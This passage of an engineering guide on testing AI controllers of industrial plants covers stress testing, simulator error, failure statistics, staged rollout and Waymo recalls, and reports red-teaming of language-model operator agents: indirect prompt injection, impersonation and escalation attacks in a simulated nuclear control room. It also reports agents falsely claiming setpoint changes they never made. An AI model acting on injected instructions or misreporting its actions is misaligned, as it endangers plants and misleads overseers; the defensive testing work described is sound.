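But a new version may pass old tests because those tests were tuned to the previous version. Sitorus and colleagues trained an adversary to set the routes of two ships so that a third ship, which had automatic collision avoidance, would hit one of them. It caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When the researchers changed the avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard, the same adversary caused only 19 collisions. After more training against both versions, it caused 55. Without that retraining, a tester might have reported that the change made the system much safer.

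Sitorus and colleagues also compared three learning algorithms, and each missed a collision that another found. Running several kinds of search takes a lot of computing time, since one training run usually took more than five days on 64 processor cores. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) questions whether testing only the hardest tasks is enough for a learned agent, and recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where its weak spots are. For example, the tank's AI might handle every storm but fail at an ordinary level of 4 metres because its training data had a gap there.

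### When the simulator is wrong

A program that searches for failures in simulation finds those caused by errors in the simulator as easily as those caused by errors in the AI. Some of the failures it finds are therefore spurious, meaning that they could not happen in reality. A detailed simulator produces fewer spurious failures but runs slowly.

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) describes a method that searches for failures in a crude simulator, then tries to reproduce each one in a detailed simulator. The program starts a few steps before the crash, where little can go differently, and learns to cause a failure from there before moving its starting point further back. If it moves back five times in a row without finding a failure, it discards the case as spurious. In the test with the largest difference between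 the simulators, the method took 6,330 steps in the detailed simulator, compared with 135,000 for a search that ran only there.

The shortcut can miss failures that have no counterpart in the crude simulator, as the paper acknowledges. The detailed simulator may also be wrong. Jäger and colleagues found that their real delivery robot strayed much further from its path than the simulated one. Warner and colleagues did not test whether their truck's collisions would happen outside the simulator.

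The model of the disturbances can also be wrong. Warner and colleagues use random position errors that grow with distance, and treat them as the worst that an acceptable sensor may produce. Their model scores the error at each moment separately, so it rates a long run of errors in the same direction as almost impossible, even though a slightly misaligned sensor would produce one. The search could therefore rank a realistic failure far below an unrealistic one.

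Engineers can check a simulator by writing down what it predicts before each rig test and comparing the prediction with the result. They should replay some simulated failures on the rig to see how many also occur there. They should also try to reproduce every rig failure in the simulator, because a failure it can't reproduce suggests that the simulator is missing something. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) automates part of this. It uses a fast model to predict which scenarios will cause a failure and corrects that model as test results come in, though a poor initial model still slows the process down.

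### The rule of three

All these methods find failures. None of them shows how rare the remaining failures are, and for that an engineer needs failure-free time. If failures occur independently at a rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in *n* years is e<sup>−λn</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

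$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 a year after one year without a failure.

The tank's calculation assumed that the AI alone would cause 0.5 overflows a year. Supporting that figure takes six years of testing without a failure. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the test has to last nine and a half years in total. The company's target for the whole tank was 0.0001 overflows a year, and supporting that would take 30,000 years without a failure.

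Running twelve tanks for six months could provide six years of experience, provided the tanks are alike and the test conditions match those of later operation. A test from April to September would provide little evidence about winter. Experience from before an update to the AI counts only if the company can show that the new version is no worse.

### Why simple safeguards are easier to test

The rule also works for devices that act on demand. If a safeguard works in all of *n* tests, its probability of failure is at most about 3/*n*, with the same confidence. Testers can create a demand whenever they like. Instead of waiting years for the AI to overfill the tank, they can fill it themselves and see whether the safeguard stops the flow.

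| What the company wants to show | Tests without a failure | Time at half an hour per test |
|---|---|---|
| The backup fails at most 1 time in 10 | 30 | 15 hours |
| The safety system fails at most 1 time in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| The safety system fails at most 1 time in 500 | 1,500 | 31 days |

With the better safety system, the tank meets its target, since 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0001. Gathering the evidence for this takes six years of experience with the AI and about a month of tests on the safeguards, instead of 30,000 years. Each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so we may be only 85% confident that all three hold.

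Engineers can also check the simplest safeguards completely. Sitorus and colleagues distinguish testing, which tries selected cases, from verification, which proves that a requirement holds in every case. If a clamp takes a level in whole centimetres and a valve opening in whole percentages, there are about 100,000 combinations, and a computer can try them all in seconds. An AI that reads twelve sensors with a thousand possible values each has 10<sup>36</sup> possible inputs, even without counting changes over time.

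The month of tests shows that a valve that has just closed 299 times will probably close again, but one that has not moved for a year may have seized. The tests therefore have to include valves that have stood still, which takes time, or draw on maintenance records from similar valves. Testing each safeguard separately also can't show that the two fail independently, which is assumed when multiplying their failure probabilities. Some tests have to stress both at once, for example with doubled inflow and a power dip.

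### What simulation and importance sampling can recover

A thousand computers, each simulating the tank a thousand times faster than real time, can cover the 30,000 years in about 11 days. A passing result would show that the simulated tank meets the target, but the real tank might not. Suppose the simulator leaves out foam, and foam causes one overflow every 500 years on the real tank. The true rate is then at least 0.002 a year, twenty times the target, and running the simulation for longer would not reveal it.

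Importance sampling reduces the computing further. The simulator draws disturbances from a distribution *q* in which dangerous ones are common, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\ \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the tank overflows mainly in severe storms, which occur on 1 day in 1,000. The simulator puts a severe storm on half the days, so each overflow in a storm gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of 10,000 simulated days have an overflow, all during storms, the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one overflow in 100,000 days. Ordinary random simulation would take about five million simulated days to produce 50 overflows.

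Koren and colleagues say that adaptive stress testing is not meant to measure the total probability of failure, and that concentrating the search around one likely failure could lead to a serious underestimate. The 94.6% for the truck measures how well the search had learned to cause collisions, not the truck's probability of failure.

Even a proper estimate can be fragile. Each calm day has a weight of about 2, so a single overflow on one would make the estimate 21 times higher. If an analyst sees no overflow in 5,000 simulated calm days, they can conclude only that the rate on such days is below about 3 in 5,000, which is sixty times the estimate for storms. The simulator therefore has to run many more calm days before anyone can ignore them. The estimate also depends directly on how common storms are. If they occur on 1 day in 200, the true rate is five times higher, and the company can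 learn how often they occur only from weather records.

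## Red-teaming language-model agents that act as operators

Fault injection and adaptive stress testing mostly disturb numerical signals, for example by freezing a sensor reading or delaying a command. A language-model agent that ran the solvent tank would also read messages. A false notice from a supplier that the level sensor reads too high could lead the agent to overfill the tank even though every sensor works.

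*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as a model following instructions in untrusted content instead of its user's. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the instructions in something the agent reads for its work, such as an email, without ever contacting the model. The consequences are worse for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent can act on the instructions.

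Adaptive stress testing ranks disturbances by how probable they are. That doesn't work for messages from an attacker, who picks whichever message does the most harm and can send it again if it works. Engineers therefore need red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and search for inputs and situations that make a system fail.

### Planning the exercise

Red-teaming needs a simulated plant with no connection to the real one or to the internet, because the testers will try to make the agent cause damage. Everything else should match the planned installation, including the model version, the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and the safeguards around it.

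The planners then decide what the adversary can reach and see. At the tank, an outsider might be able to email the control room and a supplier might be able to revise a manual, but neither could type commands into the valve's controller. An adversary who sees only whether the inlet moved resembles a real outsider, while one who sees all the agent's records gives a better idea of the worst case. Either should have several turns, since a real attacker can build trust or try something else after a refusal.

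Testers should measure harm by the state of the simulated plant, because the agent's own account is unreliable. At the tank, they would check whether the level passed 10 metres, and record the highest level and any emergency trip. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints at a real air-handling plant in a Korean research institute. In at least 4 of 14 runs, the agents reported changes they had not made. One agent, which nobody was attacking, sent no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, and it gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of them.

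The agent should not be able to see how the test is scored. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents that carry out grid studies, a hidden program recomputes the physics. One of its scores counts a reported dangerous situation only if the agent's log shows that the agent ran the calculation to check it.

An agent that refused every request would pass a test made up only of attacks, but it would be useless. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, therefore includes harmless tasks and approved changes, and counts how often the safeguards block legitimate work. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) treats holding, checking or escalating as correct when the evidence is poor or the agent lacks authority. At the tank, holding is correct only if the level isn't rising, so the test has to simulate what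 happens after the agent decides to wait.

The logs should record every message, tool call, safeguard decision and plant reading, so testers can trace an overflow back to the message that caused it. After each fix, they replay the recorded attack to see whether it still works, then let the adversary look for a new one.

Finally, the testers run the same scenarios without an adversary. Suppose 15 of 100 attacked sessions end in an overflow, but 6 of 100 ordinary sessions do too. The attacks then account for only about 9 of the 15 overflows, and blocking outsiders' messages would not prevent the other 6.

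### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026), the most detailed published exercise of this kind, simulates a nuclear control room staffed by five agents. A senior operator makes the final decisions, one operator runs the reactor side, another runs the turbine side, a field operator does minor jobs, and a safety adviser reviews decisions. In each run, the same language model plays all five roles.

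The simulator tracks six critical safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, carrying that heat away from the plant, keeping the coolant system intact, keeping the containment building intact, and controlling radioactivity. A session ends as soon as the plant loses one of them, and the log shows which message caused the loss.

Fixed rules assign each action a level of authority based on its type, the equipment and the state of the plant, so an agent cannot pass off a major action as routine, whatever messages it has received. The rules always block some actions, such as bypassing safety equipment. Others need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human supervisor.

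A language model plays the adversary and can send messages through four channels. It can write as an outsider, pose as an insider such as a manager, issue suppliers' notices and draft procedures, or speak through a compromised assistant program that the operators consult. It has up to ten turns and receives a short summary after each one of what its message caused.

The researchers recorded many such sessions and replayed 149 of them, with the adversary's messages unchanged, against four models.

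| Model | Sessions in which the plant lost a safety function | Sessions that defeated only this model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 |

These rates are high if an attacker can keep trying. With an independent 11.4% chance of success in each session, an attacker would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in ten sessions.

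No session defeated all four models, but 50 of the 149 defeated at least one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap. They suggest that a panel of different models, any one of which could veto an action, might have stopped every attack, though they call this an upper bound.

The numbers don't support a conclusion that strong. If the four models had failed independently at these rates, at least one would have failed in about 55 sessions, and almost certainly there would have been no session in which all four failed. The observed overlap is therefore roughly what chance would produce, or slightly more. Each model was also tested on each recording only once, so nobody knows whether it would fail in the same sessions again, and some apparent weaknesses of individual models may be due to chance.

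The differences between types of attack are probably more useful, although the numbers are small. Gemma lost a safety function in 7 of 18 sessions when the adversary tried to get a pressure alarm silenced, compared with 1 of 18 for GPT. GPT did worst against an adversary posing as the plant manager, losing a safety function in 5 of 19 sessions, while Claude and Gemma each lost one in a single session. A company should give most weight to the results for the kinds of message its own agent will receive.

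### Replayed attacks and fresh ones

In a separate experiment, the adversary wrote new attacks against two of the models, adapting each message to what had happened so far. GPT lost a safety function in 23.7% of 574 sessions and Claude in 37.5%. These attacks succeeded two to four times as often as replayed ones. Claude had the best result of all four models under replay but did worse than GPT under the new attacks.

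One likely reason is that recorded messages don't change in response to what a new team of agents does. The selection of recordings may also matter. The researchers kept only sessions in which the adversary sent at least three messages, which probably removed many of the quickest successful attacks, since nearly all successful attacks succeeded within the first three messages.

The range of 8.7% to 12.1% therefore probably understates how vulnerable these teams are to an adversary who adapts. Replay is useful for checking whether a fix stopped a known attack, but it is a bad way to choose between models, especially when some of the recordings come from attacks on one of those models, as they did here.

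Posing as someone with authority was the most successful strategy in the fresh attacks, with success rates of 37.8% against GPT and 54.2% against Claude. Gradual escalation was the second most successful. Attempts to extract the agents' hidden instructions led to a lost safety function in only about one session in ten.

### Safeguards that depend on the model

The fresh attacks also tested two safeguards. One was a set of ten guardrails, which are checks between the agents and the plant, such as verifying a sender's signature or requiring a second agent to agree. The other was the safety adviser, which could object to a decision but not veto it. Each percentage below comes from about 72 sessions.

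| Start of the session | Guardrails | Adviser | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | off | no | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Normal operation | off | yes | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Normal operation | on | no | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Normal operation | on | yes | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | off | no | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Coolant leak | off | yes | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | on | no | 29.2% | 44.4% |
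| Coolant leak | on | yes | 29.2% | 33.3% |

In normal operation with the guardrails on, adding the adviser cut the number of sessions GPT lost from 15 to 1 but raised Claude's from 24 to 31. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a safeguard helping one model and harming another. The benefit for GPT is clear, but with so few sessions, differences of less than about 15 percentage points, including Claude's increase, could easily be chance. During a coolant leak with the guardrails off, GPT did much worse with the adviser than without it, so the adviser's effect seems to depend on the situation as well as the model.

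The logs are better evidence than the percentages. They show that the adviser running on Claude approved many impersonators' requests that the adviser running on GPT opposed. An adviser that uses the same model as the operators is therefore a poor source of a second opinion, just as a second copy of an AI is a poor backup.

The researchers also suspect that Claude more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose, which the guardrails did not recognise as commands. A plant can prevent this by moving valves only in response to commands that are in a fixed format and have passed every check.

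*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) found a similar pattern without any adversary. Its agents handled 20 fault scenarios in a simulated chemical plant, 18 of which stopped the plant if no agent intervened. When the small model GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, the plant stopped in 9 scenarios. Adding a second call to the same model to judge each proposed action raised this to 11, while a set of fixed rules reduced it to 5. For the even smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios with neither check, 15 with the judge and 7 with the rules. The rules did not help Qwen3 8B, which had 8 stops with them and 7 without. The study ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two scenarios means little.

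A supplier's claim that its guardrails cut successful attacks by some percentage is incomplete unless the supplier says which model they were tested with. A company has to test the exact model and safeguards it will install.

### How far the nuclear results carry over

The simulated plant consists of text descriptions and simple rules with 14 process variables. NRT-Bench can show that messages push a team of agents into harmful decisions, but not what those decisions would do to a real reactor. The four models are also small, and larger models may respond differently.

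The program that stands in for the human supervisor could bias the results in either direction. A real supervisor might notice that a request makes no sense, or might approve it without reading it after dozens of others that night. Attacks aimed at this approval step succeeded in 37.5% of sessions against GPT and 49.2% against Claude, so part of the overall failure rate may come from this program.

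The researchers count failures without an adversary separately, but their main results don't show how common these were. This is a serious gap because 94 of the 149 replayed sessions began with a coolant leak, which weakens a safety function by itself. Some of those plants might have lost that function without any attack.

### Failures without an attacker

Other studies suggest that such failures are common enough to be counted separately. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a drum of liquid was leaking and the agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, when it would have run for 46 if the agent had done nothing. In four other scenarios, the researchers found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits, so the right decision was to call for help. A test that rewards only continued production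 would penalise an agent for calling for help.

The simulator also paused the plant while the agent computed each decision. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to nearly 7 minutes, depending on the model and the checks. The level in the solvent tank could rise by 0.7 metres in 7 minutes, so testers should keep the simulated plant running during decisions.

Errors can also arise between agents. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a local grid run by three agents, which respectively forecast demand, estimated the state of the grid and issued commands. The study inserted errors of the kind such agents make. In the worst case, a mistake of unit or scale in the last agent's message raised the voltage to 6.7% above its nominal value, past the 5% limit. No measurement was wrong and no agent reported a problem. However, only 3 of the 257 errors inserted into the first two agents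 led to an unsafe action.

At the Korean air-handling plant, a layer of fixed limits blocked 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. The researchers had deliberately not told the agents which setpoint they could change, and 15 of the blocked commands were for a different one. The agents still reached their target in 12 of 14 runs, and every setpoint change went through the safety layer. Blocked commands are worth recording in any such test because they show what the agent would have done without the limits.

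Some studies of safeguards cannot provide a failure rate for agents. In Rafy's test, for example, a random program, not a language model, generated the grid commands.

### Testing again after each change

The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology. According to the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), ordinary benchmarks change only the model. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings, so a good score may not carry over to a plant where those differ.

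Stormbreaker lets users change one or more of these components and measure the effect. It can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails, which shows how much margin the agent has. Stormbreaker extends an earlier testbed, Mjölnir, to which companies can upload their energy-sector models for adversarial tests (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). The department's announcements describe what the testbeds can do but give no results for any model.

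With five components and two versions of each, changing one component at a time takes 6 set-ups instead of 32, but it can miss the effects of combinations. In the nuclear control room, the adviser alone cut GPT's losses in normal operation from 26.4% to 18.1%, and the guardrails alone cut them to 20.8%. Together they cut losses to 1.4%, much lower than one would expect from the separate results. Another pair might interfere with each other just as unexpectedly. Testers therefore also need to run the complete set-up, and to run it again whenever the company changes the model, its instructions, its tools or a safeguard.

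If none of 149 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 2%, by the rule of three, and the test doesn't measure the risk from kinds of attack that nobody tried. Checks that the agent chooses to make don't remove this uncertainty either, since a planted note led some of Xia's agents to approve unsafe requests.

The tank's other safeguards must therefore keep it safe even when an attacker controls the agent. Together, the backup controller and the emergency system fail to stop one in 1,000 attempted overflows. An attacker with a 70% chance of success over ten sessions adds 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007 expected overflows in one night, which is seven times the company's target for a year. This estimate is optimistic because it holds only for an attack at a random time. An attacker who can read the maintenance schedule would wait until the backup is out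 of service, so some of the red team's sessions should start with the backup switched off.

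## Giving the AI authority in stages and rehearsing the fallback

Simulators, test rigs and red teams will miss some failures, which then appear on the live plant. A company can limit the harm by giving the AI little authority at first and more as its record grows. The company should write down the conditions for each step in advance, because once the AI is saving money every week, managers will find it easy to explain away a bad result.

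### Four steps into live operation

For the solvent tank, the steps could look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Step | Start when | Measure | Go back a step if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: the AI receives live data, but nothing carries out its commands | The AI has passed its rig and red-team tests | Late outputs, and commands the safety filter would have changed | Nobody can explain an unsafe command |
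| Advice: operators enter the settings they agree with | Two months in shadow mode have produced no unexplained unsafe command | How often operators refuse, why, and what the level does afterwards | Operators refuse more than 1 suggestion in 20 as unsafe |
| Narrow control: the AI opens the inlet up to 30%, and only below 7 metres | Six months of advice have gone well, and the backup has passed a live rehearsal | Corrections by the filter and takeovers by the backup | A safeguard has to prevent an overflow twice in a year, or the emergency system trips |
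| Wider control: any opening, up to the filter's limit | A year of narrow control has covered every season and product | The same, plus signs of drift | The same, or someone changes the tank in a way the tests did not cover |

Shadow mode requires few resources, but it tests the AI only in situations that the present controller creates. If operators never let the level pass 7 metres, shadow mode can't show what the AI would do at 8. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in the Trane cooling trials. The old rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so a model trained on its records often predicted energy use from the sensor readings alone. Its predictions were accurate but useless for choosing better settings.

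At the advice stage, the AI's choices affect the plant for the first time, and a person checks each one. The check is of little use if suggestions arrive faster than operators can consider them, or if operators accept them out of habit. The company should therefore look at why operators reject suggestions, as well as how often.

A year of narrow control is too short to confirm the assumed rate of 0.5 overflows a year, but it is long enough to reveal an AI that is much worse. The chance that safeguards will have to prevent two or more overflows in a year is only 9% if the assumed rate is right, but 96% if the true rate is 5 a year. A second prevented overflow within the year is therefore a good reason to return the AI to the previous stage.

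CISA also wants owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and to limit the AI's active control when no person is in the loop. Two well-known deployments began with a person approving the AI's actions and later removed that step.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google's data-centre operators received recommendations from neural networks trained on past sensor readings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) explains that other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break any operating limits. Engineers switched the recommendations on and off at a live data centre, and cooling used 40% less energy when the recommendations were on.

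Operators found it too much work to carry out the AI's recommendations by hand and asked for automation. By 2018 the AI controlled the cooling directly at several data centres, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Every five minutes it picked actions in the cloud, discarded those in which it had low confidence, and checked the rest against limits the operators had written. The data centre's own control system then checked the commands against a second set of limits before carrying them out. If the AI broke a limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the conventional rules at any time.

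Google had deliberately given the AI a narrower range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings as a result. Improvement over past performance rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures come from the companies' own announcements, and the 40% from 2016 isn't directly comparable because it comes from a test at one site.

The Trane trials, which used a similar algorithm, show how hard it is to write such limits. The agent had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. Building managers had never had to express their rules so exactly, and some combinations of rules left no permitted action. Other limits were so tight that the old controller broke them too.

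Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the old controller for three months at each site, and excluded the first two hours after every handover from the comparison. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved least in hot weather under heavy load, when the equipment was already near its maximum. The alternation was meant to make the comparison fair, but it also meant that the old controller, which was the fallback, ran every other day, so a fault in it could not have stayed hidden for long.

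### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The other deployment is at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A learned controller from the automation company Yokogawa runs a column there that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes, because conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat.

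The engineers trained the controller on a simulator, then used past data to check how it would have acted, including when problems occurred. According to Yokogawa (2022), they also ran it on live data and checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators manually entered the settings they accepted. In January 2022 the AI took direct control within rule-based limits, with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still active. It ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any out-of-specification product.

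The operators were less calm than this record suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during those 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Six months of advice had evidently not prepared them for everything the AI would do. An operator who feels they need permission may wait too long in a real emergency, so the plant should tell its crews beforehand that nobody will blame them for a needless stop.

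The plant formally adopted the controller after about a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control, counting only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. ENEOS told a Yokogawa conference that by September 2026 the AI had run for more than four years without model-related problems, according to Control Global coverage sponsored by Yokogawa. This is an impressive record for one column, but it covers more than one version of the model. The 2023 announcement stresses that the same model could stay in use after plant modifications, whereas the later customer story describes a more stable version that started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown.

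ENEOS gave the AI a task that conventional control had not solved and kept the existing control loops that worked well. That seems a sensible rule for other plants, since the benefit is larger for such tasks and operators already know how to do them by hand.

### Finding faults in safeguards that rarely act

At every stage, the AI depends on safeguards that can develop faults unnoticed while idle. Engineers look for these faults with proof tests, in which they trigger the safeguard and check the result.

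If faults appear at a rate λ and a test every *T* years finds and repairs all of them, a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. For one channel, meaning a single chain of sensor, logic and valve without a spare, the probability that a dormant fault is present when the tank needs protection is roughly

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

Suppose the tank's safety system develops a dormant fault once in 50 years (λ = 0.02) and the backup controller once in five (λ = 0.2). With yearly tests, the safety system fails on 1 demand in 100 and the backup controller on 1 in 10, the figures used for the tank so far.

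| Time between tests | Backup fails | Safety system fails | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 year | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 3 months | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.00003 |

Testing every three months would meet the company's target of 0.0001 without any new equipment. The last row is too optimistic, though, because it includes only dormant faults, and a backup that works in a test can still be too slow in a storm.

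Staggering the tests also reduces the risk, because a dormant fault is most likely to be present just before a test. If the company tests both safeguards on the same day each year, their worst periods coincide, and the tank overflows about 0.00067 times a year. Testing them six months apart lowers this to about 0.00042. The change costs nothing, and it makes one technician less likely to leave both safeguards switched off by mistake.

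Tests also miss some faults. Suppose the three-monthly test shows that the emergency valve moves but not that it seals, and that a fifth of its faults are leaks that only an overhaul every ten years reveals. The probability of failure is then

$$0.02 \times \left(0.8 \times \frac{0.25}{2} + 0.2 \times \frac{10}{2}\right) = 0.022$$

That is almost nine times the 0.0025 in the table, and worse than a complete test once a year. Very frequent testing can also do harm. If each test disables the safety system for four hours, weekly tests leave the tank unprotected 2.4% of the time, unless the crew keeps the inlet shut during each test.

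Testing each part separately does not show that the parts work in sequence, so the company also needs to trip the whole fallback on a schedule. With the tank at 4 metres and someone standing at the hand valve, engineers feed the monitor a false reading of 9.5 metres. The monitor should remove the AI from command, the backup should close the inlet, and the control room should get the right alarm. The crew can combine this test with its drills in running the plant by hand. A real trip also counts as a test if the logs show that every part worked.

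The backup controller can also stop working because someone renames a sensor, lets a password expire or fills a disk. The company should therefore rehearse switching to it after every change to the control network, as well as on fixed dates.

### Updates, rollback and logs

An update can introduce a fault in behaviour that nobody meant to change. A long-standing feature keeps Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what others intend to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

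According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October and began installing a fix on 5 November. The cars caused no collisions but received 12 citations.

Regression tests, which repeat old tests on each new version, are the main defence against this kind of fault. They work only if they include the right scenes, in this case a bus that stands with its arm out long enough for the car to stop waiting. Luo and colleagues added tests of the model itself. For example, they had it predict how energy use would change if a chiller's temperature setting moved by half a degree Fahrenheit, and compared the prediction with what engineers expected. A similar test for the tank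 would check that the model predicts the level will rise faster when the inlet opens further.

These quick tests matter most where the model changes often. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so no version built up a long record. A company that does this has to rely mainly on its limits and fallback, whereas ENEOS can test each version at length.

Installing an update on a few machines first limits the damage a fault can do. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears once in 2,000 car-days. If 3,000 cars run it, there will be 1.5 cases a day on average, so if the company needs two weeks to respond to the first case, about 21 more will follow. If only 150 cars run it, about one more will follow. However, the first case then takes an average of 13 days to appear, so the company has to wait weeks before it installs the update on more cars. Waymo also releases software gradually,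 but the first known school-bus case came after the August version had reached most of the fleet.

Rolling back to the previous version is the quickest remedy if it works. The production team in Yokkaichi says it can return immediately to its current model if a new one performs poorly. At the tank, rollback would fail if the sensors had since switched from percentages to metres. The company should keep the old model's settings and data formats along with the model itself, and practise rolling back before it installs the new version.

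To find out what went wrong, engineers need a log of what the AI read, what it commanded and what the equipment actually did, with the time and the model version. The AI should not be able to change this log. CISA adds that logs should identify the AI separately from other machines and users. For the tank, the log takes little storage, since twenty numbers a second come to about 14 megabytes a day.

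### Waymo's 2026 recalls

Two recalls in 2026 show how a company can respond to failures its tests missed. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means new software or new restrictions, which Waymo can apply remotely because it owns the cars.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio. The same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This narrowed the operating envelope, the range of conditions for which the AI has been designed and tested. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and in May Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

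On 20 May another empty car drove onto a flooded road, this time in Atlanta, despite the interim restrictions. The Next Web reports that the flooding began before the official flash-flood warning. Waymo then halted service in five cities (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*) and later resumed it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that one car in Atlanta needed recovery and a handful of others were temporarily held up.

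An operating envelope that depends on a weather warning is no more reliable than the warning. The car in San Antonio had better information because it had detected the water. A rule to stop before any water of unknown depth would have used that information, but it would also make the car stop for harmless puddles, possibly in front of fast traffic. Waymo could accept more of those stops in heavy rain, when deep water is more likely.

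The second recall concerned motorway construction zones. One car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began its review the next day and restricted motorway driving until the company had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or done both.

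This time the committee restricted motorway driving until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. Tolomia reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (2026) that the suspension was nationwide. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo began updating 3,871 vehicles on 16 June and returning to motorways on 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be in one.

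Waymo was right to restrict where its cars could drive within a day of the May events, long before it had a fix. Its April response was weaker. If it had taken the cars off those roads after a single entry into a closed construction zone, the five events on 19 April might not have happened. The first set of improvements also dealt mainly with planned closures, and the cars returned to motorways with a related weakness that nobody had found. Before widening the limits again, a company should test many variants of the situation that caused the problem, including closures marked only by cones or only by signs.

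### Who may restart the AI

After a trip, the plant loses the savings from the AI, so the people on shift may want to restart the AI quickly. The rules for restarting it should depend on what happened.

If the backup took over at 9.45 metres and lowered the level as planned, the AI can resume control automatically below the handback level. Automatic restarts still need a limit, such as one a day, or control may switch between the AI and the backup all night while the underlying problem gets worse.

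After an emergency trip, a person has to decide. The operator on duty should be able to stop the AI alone but not restart it alone. A restart could require the shift supervisor and a process engineer who did not build the model. They would need to see three things:

- a cause that fits the log and readings from a sensor the AI does not use;
- a replay of the event in simulation, in which the repaired system stays within its limits;
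- a successful proof test of every safeguard that acted or should have acted.

The AI should then spend at least a shift in shadow mode, because its recent readings come from an abnormal period. After that, it should have only narrow control before it regains its previous authority.

If nobody finds the cause of a fault, keeping the AI off indefinitely is the safest choice, but a company may reasonably let it give advice while engineers collect more data. The AI should not regain direct control just because nothing has happened for a week. If the fault appears five times a year on average, there is a 91% chance that it won't appear in a given week, even if nobody has fixed anything. Baidu returned to only the outer districts of Wuhan with the cause still undisclosed, which at least limits the harm from a repeat.

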